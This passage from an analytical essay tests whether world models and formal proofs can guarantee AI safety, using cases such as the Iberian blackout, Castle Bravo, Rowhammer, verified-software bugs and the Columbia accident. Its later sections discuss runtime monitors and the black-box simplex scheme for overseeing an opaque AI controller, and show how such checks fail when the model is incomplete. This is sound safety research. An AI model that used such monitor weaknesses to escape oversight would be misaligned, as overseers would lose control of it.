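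After the blackout, the western grid's coordinating council began to require a baseline performance test of each power station, with updates every five years, and engineers fed the results into the grid model (*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data*, 2015). BPA also started a project to nudge the direct-current line and measure how quickly the resulting oscillation dies away. This measures the damping of the whole grid without relying on a model of any component.

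Testing a grid model once is not enough. Allen and Kosterev (2013) warn in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* that grid models become less accurate as new generators and new kinds of demand appear, and that several component errors too small to matter individually can add up to a significant one. Demand remains the weakest part of these models. A presentation for NASPI, a North American group that promotes precisely timed grid measurements, acknowledges that engineers can tune a demand model to reproduce past events. But according to NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), such a model can predict how demand will respond in future "only in principle, and not in detail".

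### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. The panel blamed many interacting factors and called the event the first of its kind in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Voltage had risen out of control, but the grid's automatic defences were designed mainly for a shortage of power.

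The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long power line supplies reactive power when lightly loaded. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that morning, which kept the voltage down.

When the voltage at a generator gets too high, a switch disconnects the generator to protect it. The grid then loses the reactive power that the generator was absorbing, and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage, so the next generator disconnects as well. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, describes such a sequence in Spain. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts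 disconnected in Badajoz, followed one second later by another 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. The grid automatically cut off customers, which helps when power is short but doesn't bring down a high voltage, because it also lightens the load on the lines.

Several reasonable arrangements had combined to leave the grid in this state. Earlier in the day, operators had damped oscillations between Spain and the rest of Europe by following an agreed procedure, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Because the voltage had been low during the oscillations, they had also disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand, which took too long. Solar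 and wind farms kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the rising voltage, and they absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell.

The voltage margins were also small. Spain's 400-kilovolt network could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, by the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. The top of Spain's normal range was therefore at most 5 kilovolts below the level at which generators could start to disconnect.

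An engineer could have worked out the feedback between voltage and disconnections from textbook physics and the official limits, but could not have predicted the actual sequence from them, because the panel found that many protective settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. A model built from the official requirements would have kept generators connected for longer than they really were. For small solar installations, such as those on roofs, the panel had to estimate the losses, partly from what one inverter manufacturer reported.

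It is hard to judge how well models can reproduce this blackout, because the panel's briefing describes the sequence and its causes but doesn't compare simulated and recorded voltages, as was done for 1996. The panel did use analysis to settle a public argument about inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that the panel concluded that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Such a conclusion can only come from a model, and it is only as reliable as the model's account of the actual blackout.

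Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reported that the investigating panel still lacked data from some Spanish network operators and generators and could not explain two of the sets of disconnections. If investigators struggle to learn how components were set even after a national blackout has occurred, engineers building a world model beforehand will struggle more. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that operators plan voltage control by simulation, which works only with accurate models and timely reassessment. One generator meant to help control the voltage had become unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody replaced it, so fewer such units were scheduled than on any other day in 2025.

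### A crowd on a bridge

In June 2000, London opened the Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge across the Thames. So many people crossed it on the first day that parts of the deck swayed sideways by up to 7 centimetres, and the operators closed it two days later. The steel was sound, and the engineers had calculated the bridge's natural frequencies correctly.

A person walking on firm ground pushes slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, about one full cycle a second. In a large crowd these pushes mostly cancel out, because people are not in step. But when the floor moves sideways, people place their feet differently to keep their balance, and on average they push in the direction in which the deck is already moving. Tests by the bridge's engineers, Arup, showed that the extra push was proportional to the speed of the deck. Suppose each walker pushes with a force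 kv, where v is the speed of the deck, while friction in the bridge resists with a force cv. With N walkers, the net force is

(Nk − c)v.

As long as the number of walkers, N, is less than c/k, friction damps out any sway. One walker more than c/k makes the sway grow. When Arup sent increasing numbers of people across one span, the sway stayed small until there were about 160 of them and then increased rapidly, so a test with 100 people would not have revealed the problem.

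Data on how people walk on solid ground could not have revealed this, because k describes how they respond to a moving floor. The usual model treated a pedestrian as a fixed pattern of forces and did not include k, so it would have predicted a steady bridge even when combined with a perfect model of the bridge. Researchers still disagree about the details. Steven Strogatz and colleagues proposed in 2005 that walkers fall into step with the deck and with one another, while Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the sway can begin before anyone is in step.

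A crowd had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975, and Japanese engineers had described a similar case on a footbridge in 1993, but design codes still dealt mainly with vertical forces. Arup stopped the Millennium Bridge's swaying by adding dozens of dampers, which increased c so much that no crowd that fits on the deck can reach the threshold. The dampers work whichever explanation of the walkers' behaviour is right.

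### Proving that the parts fit together

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s, gives proponents of verification a good reply to many of these cases. Instead of assuming that a part's neighbours will behave normally, engineers write down exactly what the part needs from them. They prove that each part behaves in a certain way as long as its inputs meet its stated assumption, then separately check that the connected parts satisfy one another's assumptions.

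Suppose a small power station supplies a steelworks. Engineers prove two things:

- If the steelworks draws at most 100 megawatts now, the station will keep the voltage between 390 and 415 kilovolts for the next second.
- If the voltage is between 380 and 420 kilovolts now, the steelworks will draw at most 90 megawatts for the next second.

The two ranges fit, because 90 is less than 100 and the range 390 to 415 lies within 380 to 420. If both conditions hold when the plant starts up, they hold a second later, and so on indefinitely. Each part relies on the other, but the reasoning isn't circular because each step relies only on the step before. Engineers don't have to simulate the two together or wait for an unusual combination of events. If the steelworks could draw 110 megawatts, the check would fail and the engineers would know before connecting anything.

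When ARIA began its programme in 2024, it listed the combining of such proofs as an open question. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, answer part of it with ARIA's funding. They describe a component as a machine with a state s, which receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i) and shows its surroundings an output v(s). Three conditions go with it: φ marks the safe states, α is the assumption about inputs, and γ is the guarantee about outputs. The component is certified if

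φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i)), and

φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

A component is certified if acceptable inputs keep it in a safe state once it is in one, and every safe state produces acceptable outputs. The wiring between components needs a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption, and the parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that certified parts joined by certified wiring always form a certified whole. They also prove that if a simplified machine is certified and a more detailed one follows it faithfully, the detailed one is certified too. Engineers could therefore replace a complicated component with such a simplified version before connecting it to anything.

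The oscillations of 1996 call for more than a fixed range of safe states, because engineers also want to know that a disturbance will die away. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far a system is from rest. It is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If engineers can show that V always falls when nothing disturbs the system, the system must settle down, and they don't have to calculate its exact path. For a system that receives a disturbance of size a from outside, a simple version of the condition is

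rate of change of V ≤ a − V.

V then has to fall whenever it is larger than the disturbance, so a small disturbance can cause only a small departure from rest.

Two such systems, with Lyapunov functions V₁ and V₂, can be connected so that the first passes a disturbance of ½V₁ to the second. V₁ then changes at a rate of at most a − V₁, and V₂ at a rate of at most ½V₁ − V₂. Their sum changes at a rate of at most a − ½V₁ − V₂, and so at most a − ½(V₁ + V₂). V₁ + V₂ is therefore a Lyapunov function for the pair, though it falls only half as fast. Capucci and Myers use "slack" for the amount of decay that a connection uses up, and their theorem requires the slacks to add up to less than the original decay. They illustrate it with two systems in series, like these.

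The same sum applies to a loop, where the second system also passes some of its disturbance back to the first. If each system passes on half of its disturbance, the total still shrinks at half speed. If each passes on 1.2 times its disturbance, the sum no longer rules out growth, and the proof fails. It would fail this way for the two voltage devices at the start of this section. A failed proof doesn't always mean that the system is unstable, though. In a series connection, which has no return path, a factor of 1.2 is harmless, and engineers can make the proof work by giving V₁ twice the weight of V₂.

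Capucci and Myers provide the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work. Nobody has yet certified a national grid this way, and it would be difficult because each part's assumptions about its neighbours must be loose enough for the neighbours to satisfy, yet strict enough that the part can cope with any behaviour they allow. A large grid has thousands of parts to fit together like this.

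### Interactions that nobody listed

The method would probably have helped in 1996. An accurate certificate for the direct-current line would have specified that the line holds its power constant only while the nearby voltage stays above some value. Someone would then have had to prove that the rest of the grid maintains that voltage, even with several lines out of service, and would have failed. For Spain, engineers would have compared the highest voltage that the network guaranteed with the lowest at which generators might disconnect, and found almost no margin between them. In both cases, the benefit comes from having to write the assumption down. But a certificate describes the component that the engineers analysed, and in Spain many installed protective settings differed from the required ones.

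The Millennium Bridge is a harder case for the method. An engineer diagramming the connections between crowd and deck in 1999 would have included the walkers' weight and the force of their steps on the deck. She would have had no reason to include the effect of the deck's sideways motion on how people walk. The certificates for the crowd, the deck and the wiring could all have been correct, and the bridge would still have swayed. Capucci and Myers prove their theorem for whatever wiring diagram they are given, so whether the real parts are connected only as the diagram shows must be validated separately. For example, a circuit diagram would show two emergency generators in the same basement as independent because they share no wire, but a flood could disable both.

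Proponents can reduce this weakness by defining the disturbance a as anything that reaches a part through a listed input. The stability proof depends only on how large a is, so it holds whatever the source. If engineers prove that a footbridge tolerates any sideways force up to a certain size, the proof covers forces within that limit from wind, walkers and causes nobody has thought of. They still have to justify the limit. On the Millennium Bridge, a limit based on people walking on solid ground would have been far too low, because the force grew with the motion it caused. The proof also doesn't cover changes to the part itself, such as a faulty repair, because they don't arrive through an input.

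## What if the cause of failure is missing from the model?

The fourth premise of the inheritance argument is that the model leaves out nothing that could cause the failure in question. Tests of the model's laws and components can't cover an equation that nobody wrote. A process missing from the model can therefore destroy the system even if the verifier made no mistake in proving the system safe.

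Dickson criticizes formal verification on the grounds that a proof works on rules and symbols, so it covers nothing the model omits. He uses missions to Mars to show how much a model can omit. About half of them have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so removing every software bug would still leave about 80% of the risk.

Software failures can't always be separated cleanly from other failures. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. A proof that the code met its specification wouldn't have helped, because the specification didn't allow for the jolt.

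Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, writes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" (quoted in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). An open world is one where things can turn up that the designers did not anticipate, such as a new kind of electric scooter on the road. Dietterich argues that to prove a system safe in such a world, its designers would have to measure their own ignorance perfectly, which is impossible.

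Both objections apply to every model, even good ones. Bridge engineers leave out the Moon's gravity, and no bridge has fallen because of that omission. So it matters how often an omission is dangerous and what protects people when it is.

### A reaction missing from the calculation

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and thought it might be anywhere from 4 to 8, but it was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

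About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium, an easily fused form of hydrogen, when a neutron hits it. The designers treated the other 60%, lithium-7, as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and this reaction made the explosion far larger. According to Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, *Dark Sun* (1995), the Los Alamos group that had measured lithium's reactions used a technique that missed this one. Slow neutrons never cause it, so no number of tests with slow neutrons would have revealed it.

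The explosion at Bikini was outside the designers' range of 4 to 8 megatons because they had left out a process, not because any law of physics failed. The range allowed only for errors in the processes they had included.

Proponents would protect against such surprises with a sound overapproximation, a model that allows at least everything the real system can do. This would have worked here if the designers had allowed for the possibility that lithium-7 was as good a fuel as lithium-6. If 40% of the lithium gives 6 megatons, then a crude proportional estimate for all of it is 6/0.4 = 15 megatons. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, because the energy isn't simply proportional to the fuel. More importantly, only somebody who doubted that lithium-7 was inert would have made this allowance, and that person could have asked for a better measurement instead.

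The designers could also have calculated an upper limit on the explosion's energy without knowing which reactions take place. The bomb weighed about 10.7 tonnes, and a kilogram of its lithium fuel can release at most about 64 kilotons, so a bomb made entirely of that fuel would release just under 700 megatons if all of it burned. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so planners would have had to keep people about five times as far away as for 6 megatons. They might have managed that in the middle of an ocean. But fallout grows much faster than that distance as the explosion gets larger, and preparing for about a hundred times as much fallout would probably have ruled out the test.

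A bound can cover an unknown mechanism if it comes from a law that limits every mechanism, such as conservation of energy. This is the strongest form of the inheritance argument, but such bounds are often too wide for the verifier to prove anything useful. A narrower bound covers the unknown mechanism only if the mechanism's effects are small enough to stay within it.

### Memory cells that disturb their neighbours

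An omission can also be harmless for decades and then become dangerous. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip rewrites every cell many times a second. In the digital model of the chip, reading one cell has no effect on any other.

In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that reading one row of memory cells over and over can corrupt data in neighbouring rows. The repeated reads make the charge in those rows leak faster, and some cells lose their bits before the next rewrite. The researchers found this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. Manufacturers had been packing cells closer together to store more data. A proof about software that assumes memory keeps its data could therefore hold on older chips but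 fail on newer ones.

The errors rarely appeared in ordinary use. Processors keep the data they use most in a separate, faster memory, so normal programs rarely read the same row of main memory often enough to cause them. An attacker can do so on purpose, and in 2015 security researchers at Google used the effect to take control of a computer. How often a missing mechanism causes failures therefore depends on who or what operates the system. An AI controller that searches widely for better ways to run a grid could try a sequence of actions that no human operator would, and decades of records from human operators would not show its effects.

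Defenders of verification see Rowhammer as a reason for more modelling. Engineers who know the mechanism can describe it mathematically and prove that a new chip behaves digitally or that a program never produces a dangerous pattern of reads. This would be worthwhile, but the new model could leave something out too. Manufacturers added protections to later chips, but in 2020 researchers showed that more complicated patterns could still flip bits in some of them.

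### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Software offers a rare chance to see exactly where a proof stops, because researchers can read all the code around it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs whose developers had proved them correct with the help of a computer. Each program runs on several machines at once and keeps copies of the same data on them, so that the service continues when a machine breaks down. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it with duplicated messages, interrupted disk operations and other faults that a real network or operating system can produce. They found 16 bugs:

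| Part of the system | What it does | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (proved) | Keeps the copies of the data consistent | 0 |
| Shim layer (not proved) | Connects the proved code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | Defines what counts as correct | 2 |
| Verification tools | Check the proof and report the result | 3 |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified programs specifically for protocol bugs and found none. That is impressive, because protocols of this kind are notoriously difficult and the records of mature programs without proofs contained many protocol bugs.

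The bugs they did find came from false assumptions about what was outside the proof. The developers of one program used a published algorithm that explicitly assumes a reliable network, but their servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data.

Another bug involved a memory limit that the proof left out. When a server that has been out of action returns, it asks another server for the requests it missed. If the returning server had missed more than 500,000, the healthy server crashed while preparing the list. A tool had generated the list-building function directly from proved code, and the function's logic was correct. But the function calls itself once for every missed request, and each call takes up some memory. The proof allowed any number of calls because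 it set no limit on memory.

This bug needed half a million missed requests, and Fonseca and colleagues discovered it only after applying fixes for two others. One of those crashed a returning server that was about 200 requests behind, and the other stopped a healthy server from answering its clients when its neighbour was about 2,500 behind. A test that briefly took a server offline would have revealed the 200-request bug, but not the half-million-request bug. The latter could also crash the healthy servers in turn until the whole service was down.

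Errors could also come from the specification and the tools. One program carries out each request exactly once, even if the request arrives twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider the feature part of what they set out to prove. Two of the bugs in the tools could let an incorrect program pass verification.

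Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified software fails, but they show that verification made bugs much easier to find. Each program had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, but all the bugs arose at the boundary between the proved code and everything else, where usually only a few hundred lines matter. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for that boundary that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The program with the least unproved code had no shim-layer bugs, and its developers had proved, among other things, that every message would fit in a network packet.

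Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes a similar point about programs that people wrote from a verified design without verifying the code. Such a program is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions, although it would have had far more bugs without the design. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in claiming that a verified design doesn't guarantee a sound program.

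In a physical system, sensors and switches correspond to the shim layer, and the world beyond them has no source code. Fonseca and colleagues could look up how the network was supposed to behave when a message got lost. A grid engineer has to think of the possibility of a flood, and then find out by experiment what an ageing switch will do in one.

### Verified software under attack

The best evidence for verification comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the DARPA programme that Ammann cites. It began in 2012, and its researchers rebuilt the software of real vehicles, using formal proofs for the most critical parts. A red team of experts whom DARPA hired to attack the vehicles easily took over a small quadcopter with its original software. After the rebuild, they could not take it over, even with the source code.

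The programme then moved on to the Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The red team had six weeks and began with control of the part of the helicopter's computer system that handled the camera. They could not get from there to the flight controls.

The engineers had assumed that the camera software might do anything its connections allowed, rather than trying to predict what an attacker would do with it. They relied on a proof that the kernel, the small program that decides which parts of a computer can communicate, would keep the camera software away from everything else. Their assumption is a sound overapproximation, and its breadth is useful because it covers every bug in the camera software, including those nobody has found.

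Six weeks of attack are also better evidence than six weeks of ordinary flying, because the red team was looking for something the engineers had missed. But the red team attacked through software, and the kernel's proof assumes that the hardware works as described. With Rowhammer, one program can alter another's memory without going through the kernel. A world model has the same problem on a larger scale, because its builders can leave open what happens behind a barrier only if they know every way through it.

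### A monitor and a backup

Engineers may still be able to catch the effects of an unknown mechanism that is missing from the model. Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and hands control to a simpler backup when the two don't match. She suggests one for the table-tennis robot, in case its three simulated springs are inaccurate.

She describes the black-box simplex architecture in the most detail. It combines an advanced controller, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, with a cautious baseline controller. At every step, a checking program uses the world model to predict where the advanced controller's next actions would take the system. If the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety from there, the advanced controller keeps control. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over while it can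 still make the system safe. The checking program needs to look only about two steps ahead, so the verifier doesn't have to prove anything about the advanced controller's behaviour over a whole year.

Suppose a power line must stay below 90°C, and in the model it warms by 4 degrees a minute when overloaded. The baseline controller always reduces the load, but the power stations take two minutes to respond, and the line warms by 8 degrees in that time. The baseline controller can therefore keep the line below 90°C if it takes over while the line is below 82°C. Each minute, the checking program predicts the temperature one minute ahead, and if the prediction is 82°C or more, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

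Now suppose the line starts at 70°C and a corroded joint, which isn't in the model, makes it warm by 6 degrees a minute instead of 4. After a minute the line is at 76°C. The checking program predicts 80°C for the next minute and lets the advanced controller continue, but the line reaches 82°C. The baseline controller then takes over, a minute too late, and the line peaks at 94°C. The check failed because it relied on the same incomplete model as the rest of the system.

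A runtime monitor would have helped. After the first minute, it would have compared the measured 76 degrees with the predicted 74 and immediately switched to the baseline controller. The line would then have peaked at 88. If the joint were worse and the line warmed by 12 degrees a minute, the difference would be even easier to detect, but the line would already be at 82 and would reach 106 even after the switch. A monitor works only if an error in the model shows up early enough for the baseline controller to act.

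Some failures leave less time than that. A hydrogen bomb explodes in about a millionth of a second. In Spain in 2025, the voltage rose too fast for staff to switch on the coils that could have lowered it. But a monitor is well suited to slow changes such as corrosion, wear and shifts in how people use electricity, and those are probably more common than sudden surprises.

Monitoring also conflicts with overapproximation. If the model predicts only that the line will stay below 85°C, a reading of 76°C is consistent with it and the monitor does not intervene. The looser the model, the later the monitor can detect a problem. Engineers can use a loose model for the proof and a precise one for the monitor, but they then have to decide how large a difference from the precise model should trigger an alarm. A threshold of half a degree might cause false alarms on every windy day, while a threshold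 of five degrees would have left the corroded joint undetected for two minutes.

The backup can depend on the same mistakes as the model. Engineers choose the baseline controller because the model predicts that it will return the system to safety. If the protective switches on a grid behave differently from their official settings, reducing the load may make matters worse, as it did in Spain. The monitor would then switch to a controller that does harm. A backup that relies on very little, such as a spring that closes a valve when the power fails, is safer in this respect. But some systems, like an aircraft in flight or a national grid in winter, cannot safely stop.

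In a complex environment, it can also be hard to recognise that something is new. This is Dietterich's main concern about open worlds. A self-driving car's monitor works from a neural network's summary of the camera images. If nothing in the training data required the network to distinguish a child in a costume from a large dog, the two may look the same in its summary, and the monitor will detect nothing unusual. Dietterich thinks engineers can try to make these summaries capture all the variety they know of, but can't guarantee that the summaries will separate the known from the unknown. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes getting machine-learning systems to recognise the limits of their knowledge as an open research problem. A temperature sensor on a power line avoids much of this difficulty, but it can only detect faults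 that change the temperature at its location.

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) treats safety as something people have to keep restoring, by looking for anomalies and near misses and redesigning the system when they find them. He says, "Design is never finished". Airlines deal with cracks in a similar way, and the approach works for mechanisms that produce small warnings before a disaster.

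### Is a guarantee that needs a monitor still a guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's post, called runtime monitoring "an excellent idea" but added that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the proof only establishes that the system is safe if the model is sound, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is unsound. Similarly, a structural engineer who is certain of her calculations still has the bridge inspected for rust, because the calculations assume there is none.

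Hatfield-Dodds has a point about the word "guarantee", which most people would not expect to depend on an unproved condition. Dietterich has suggested "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that can be proved if certain assumptions are granted. He would measure progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions. His term would be more accurate and give Dickson less to object to.

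Ammann's broader answer is that every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the real world, and that with a world model, people can at least examine those assumptions explicitly. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also stresses that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For instance, biologists had recently discovered unfamiliar RNA structures in the human gut and had little idea what they do.

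But a list of things that could go wrong has omissions too, for the same reason. Building a model also forces people to ask questions that they might skip when making a list. *Specula* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes an automated tool that writes formal specifications of existing programs and searches them for sequences of events that lead to errors. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 projects, and 207 of them were new. The search found 200 of the 249, and the tool found the other 49 just by reading the code and building the model. These are the developers' own figures. They had reported 89 of the bugs to the programs' maintainers, who had confirmed 68 at the time of writing.

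Writing assumptions down helps less when the modellers don't know they are making them. The designers of Castle Bravo knew their fuel was mostly lithium-7, so a reviewer who saw "lithium-7 does not react" on a list of assumptions could have asked how anyone had measured that. Before 2014, few software engineers would have thought to write "reading one memory cell does not change another". Kim and colleagues discovered that it can by reading real chips in a pattern that normal programs avoid. They could have studied the digital model for years without learning this.

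## Does a model tuned on normal conditions hold in extreme ones?

An aircraft wing's lift increases by about the same amount for each degree the wing tilts into the oncoming air, up to roughly 15 degrees. Beyond that, the air stops following the top of the wing and the lift drops, which pilots call a stall. A straight line fitted to measurements between 0 and 10 degrees would be an excellent closure model for normal flight. At 20 degrees, however, it would predict about twice as much lift as at 10, while a real wing might produce no more than it did at 10. Unlike the Castle Bravo designers' model, which left out a process, this one includes the process but uses a formula that is wrong outside the validated domain.

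Failures cluster outside the conditions in which a model was validated, partly because engineers design systems to survive common conditions and fix whatever breaks under them. Most of the remaining failures happen under high loads, at high speeds or with little margin, and the records contain few examples of such conditions. A grid that spends one hour in 100,000 under extreme strain yields about one hour of relevant data every eleven years. Engineers can create extreme conditions on purpose, but the tests are expensive and often destroy the equipment. Physical systems also tend to behave differently in extreme conditions. For example, steel yields, air separates from a wing, and motors stall when the voltage sags.

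### Foam against a wing

The day after the Space Shuttle *Columbia* took off in January 2003, engineers studying the launch films saw a large piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Analysts at Boeing estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which calculated how deeply debris would penetrate the Shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Spaceflight Now reproduces the accident board's account of their analysis.

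Crater was a formula that engineers had fitted to tests in which they fired foam, ice and metal at tiles. It suited debris of about 3 cubic inches. The analysts had two estimates of the foam's size, 20 by 20 by 2 inches (800 cubic inches) and 20 by 16 by 6 inches (1,920 cubic inches). The larger is 640 times the volume that Crater suited, though the board's own best estimate was 400 times. Nobody had used Crater before to judge a strike while a Shuttle was in orbit.

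Crater predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the thickness of a tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because the formula ignored the dense lower layer of the tile, which is much stronger than the rest, and because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small debris. The point about the dense layer was sensible physics, but nobody had checked whether Crater still overstated the damage when the debris was hundreds of times larger.

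In fact the foam had hit the leading edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The analysts had a similar formula for these panels, which engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984 because they thought ice was the only realistic threat. It predicted that ice would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. Among the possible strikes, the analysts considered one on the leading edge at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Boeing's slides from a week into the flight, noted that there were no test data for foam on this material.

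*Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a carbon panel at 237 metres a second, and it punched a hole 40 centimetres across. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the damage surprised the testers, because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel.

The engineers knew that the strike was outside their experience. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), they requested photographs of the wing in orbit because they could not reliably predict the damage without them. Managers cancelled the request, and the engineers gave an answer without pictures or a better model.

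### Beyond the stall

A flight simulator combines Newton's laws, which hold at any angle, with tables of lift, drag and control response taken largely from flight tests. Manufacturers had plenty of measurements from normal flight but few from beyond the stall, because test pilots would have had to risk a large aircraft to collect more. Airlines taught pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, and the simulators only had to be accurate up to about that point.

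In February 2009, the captain of a regional airliner near Buffalo, New York, responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people. Congress then told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make airlines train their pilots in full stalls. A simulator that misrepresented how an aircraft behaves beyond the stall could have taught them the wrong reactions. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) therefore introduced technical standards for simulating full stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes and flight in icing conditions. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA set 2019 as the date for the full-stall training.

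Under these standards, a simulator for stall training has to represent the aircraft up to at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the stall becomes unmistakable. Flight measurements are scarce at those angles, so manufacturers may use wind-tunnel data and analysis. A pilot who knows how the aircraft or a similar one stalls has to check the result. For training in unusual attitudes, a display shows the instructor when the simulated aircraft leaves the range that the data support.

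The regulators did not trust a simulator in a stall just because its physics was correct and it matched normal flight well. But they accepted weaker evidence for flight beyond the stall than they demand for normal flight. This is reasonable for training, because a simulator that stalls at slightly the wrong speed can still teach a pilot to lower the nose. Calculating how often airliners will crash after a stall would require much better data.

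### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting comes closest to a direct test of the inheritance argument, because meteorologists run two kinds of model on the same weather. Physics-based models calculate how air moves and exchanges heat from the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy. Clouds, turbulence and heat exchange with the ground happen on scales too small for the calculation, so these models approximate them with closures that meteorologists have tuned. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and most contain no explicit laws. In the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, they are level-1 world models. If physical laws make a model reliable in rare conditions, physics-based models should handle extreme weather better than learned ones.

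Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested a learned model on storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet on weather data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which took out nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained another version on a dataset of the same reduced size that still included strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then used the trained models to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

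The versions whose training data included strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without them did not, and when it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the other versions fell below 970, the level Sun and colleagues used for Category 5. Yet it was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, and the forecasts themselves didn't either.

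FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. It could then apply some of what it had learned from Pacific storms to the Atlantic, and vice versa. The version trained on all the data forecast the strength of storms fairly well, but even it broke a basic physical balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a storm. The experiment compares versions of one early learned model, so it doesn't establish how a physics-based model would do if nobody had tuned its closures on strong cyclones.

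Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. Their grid had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

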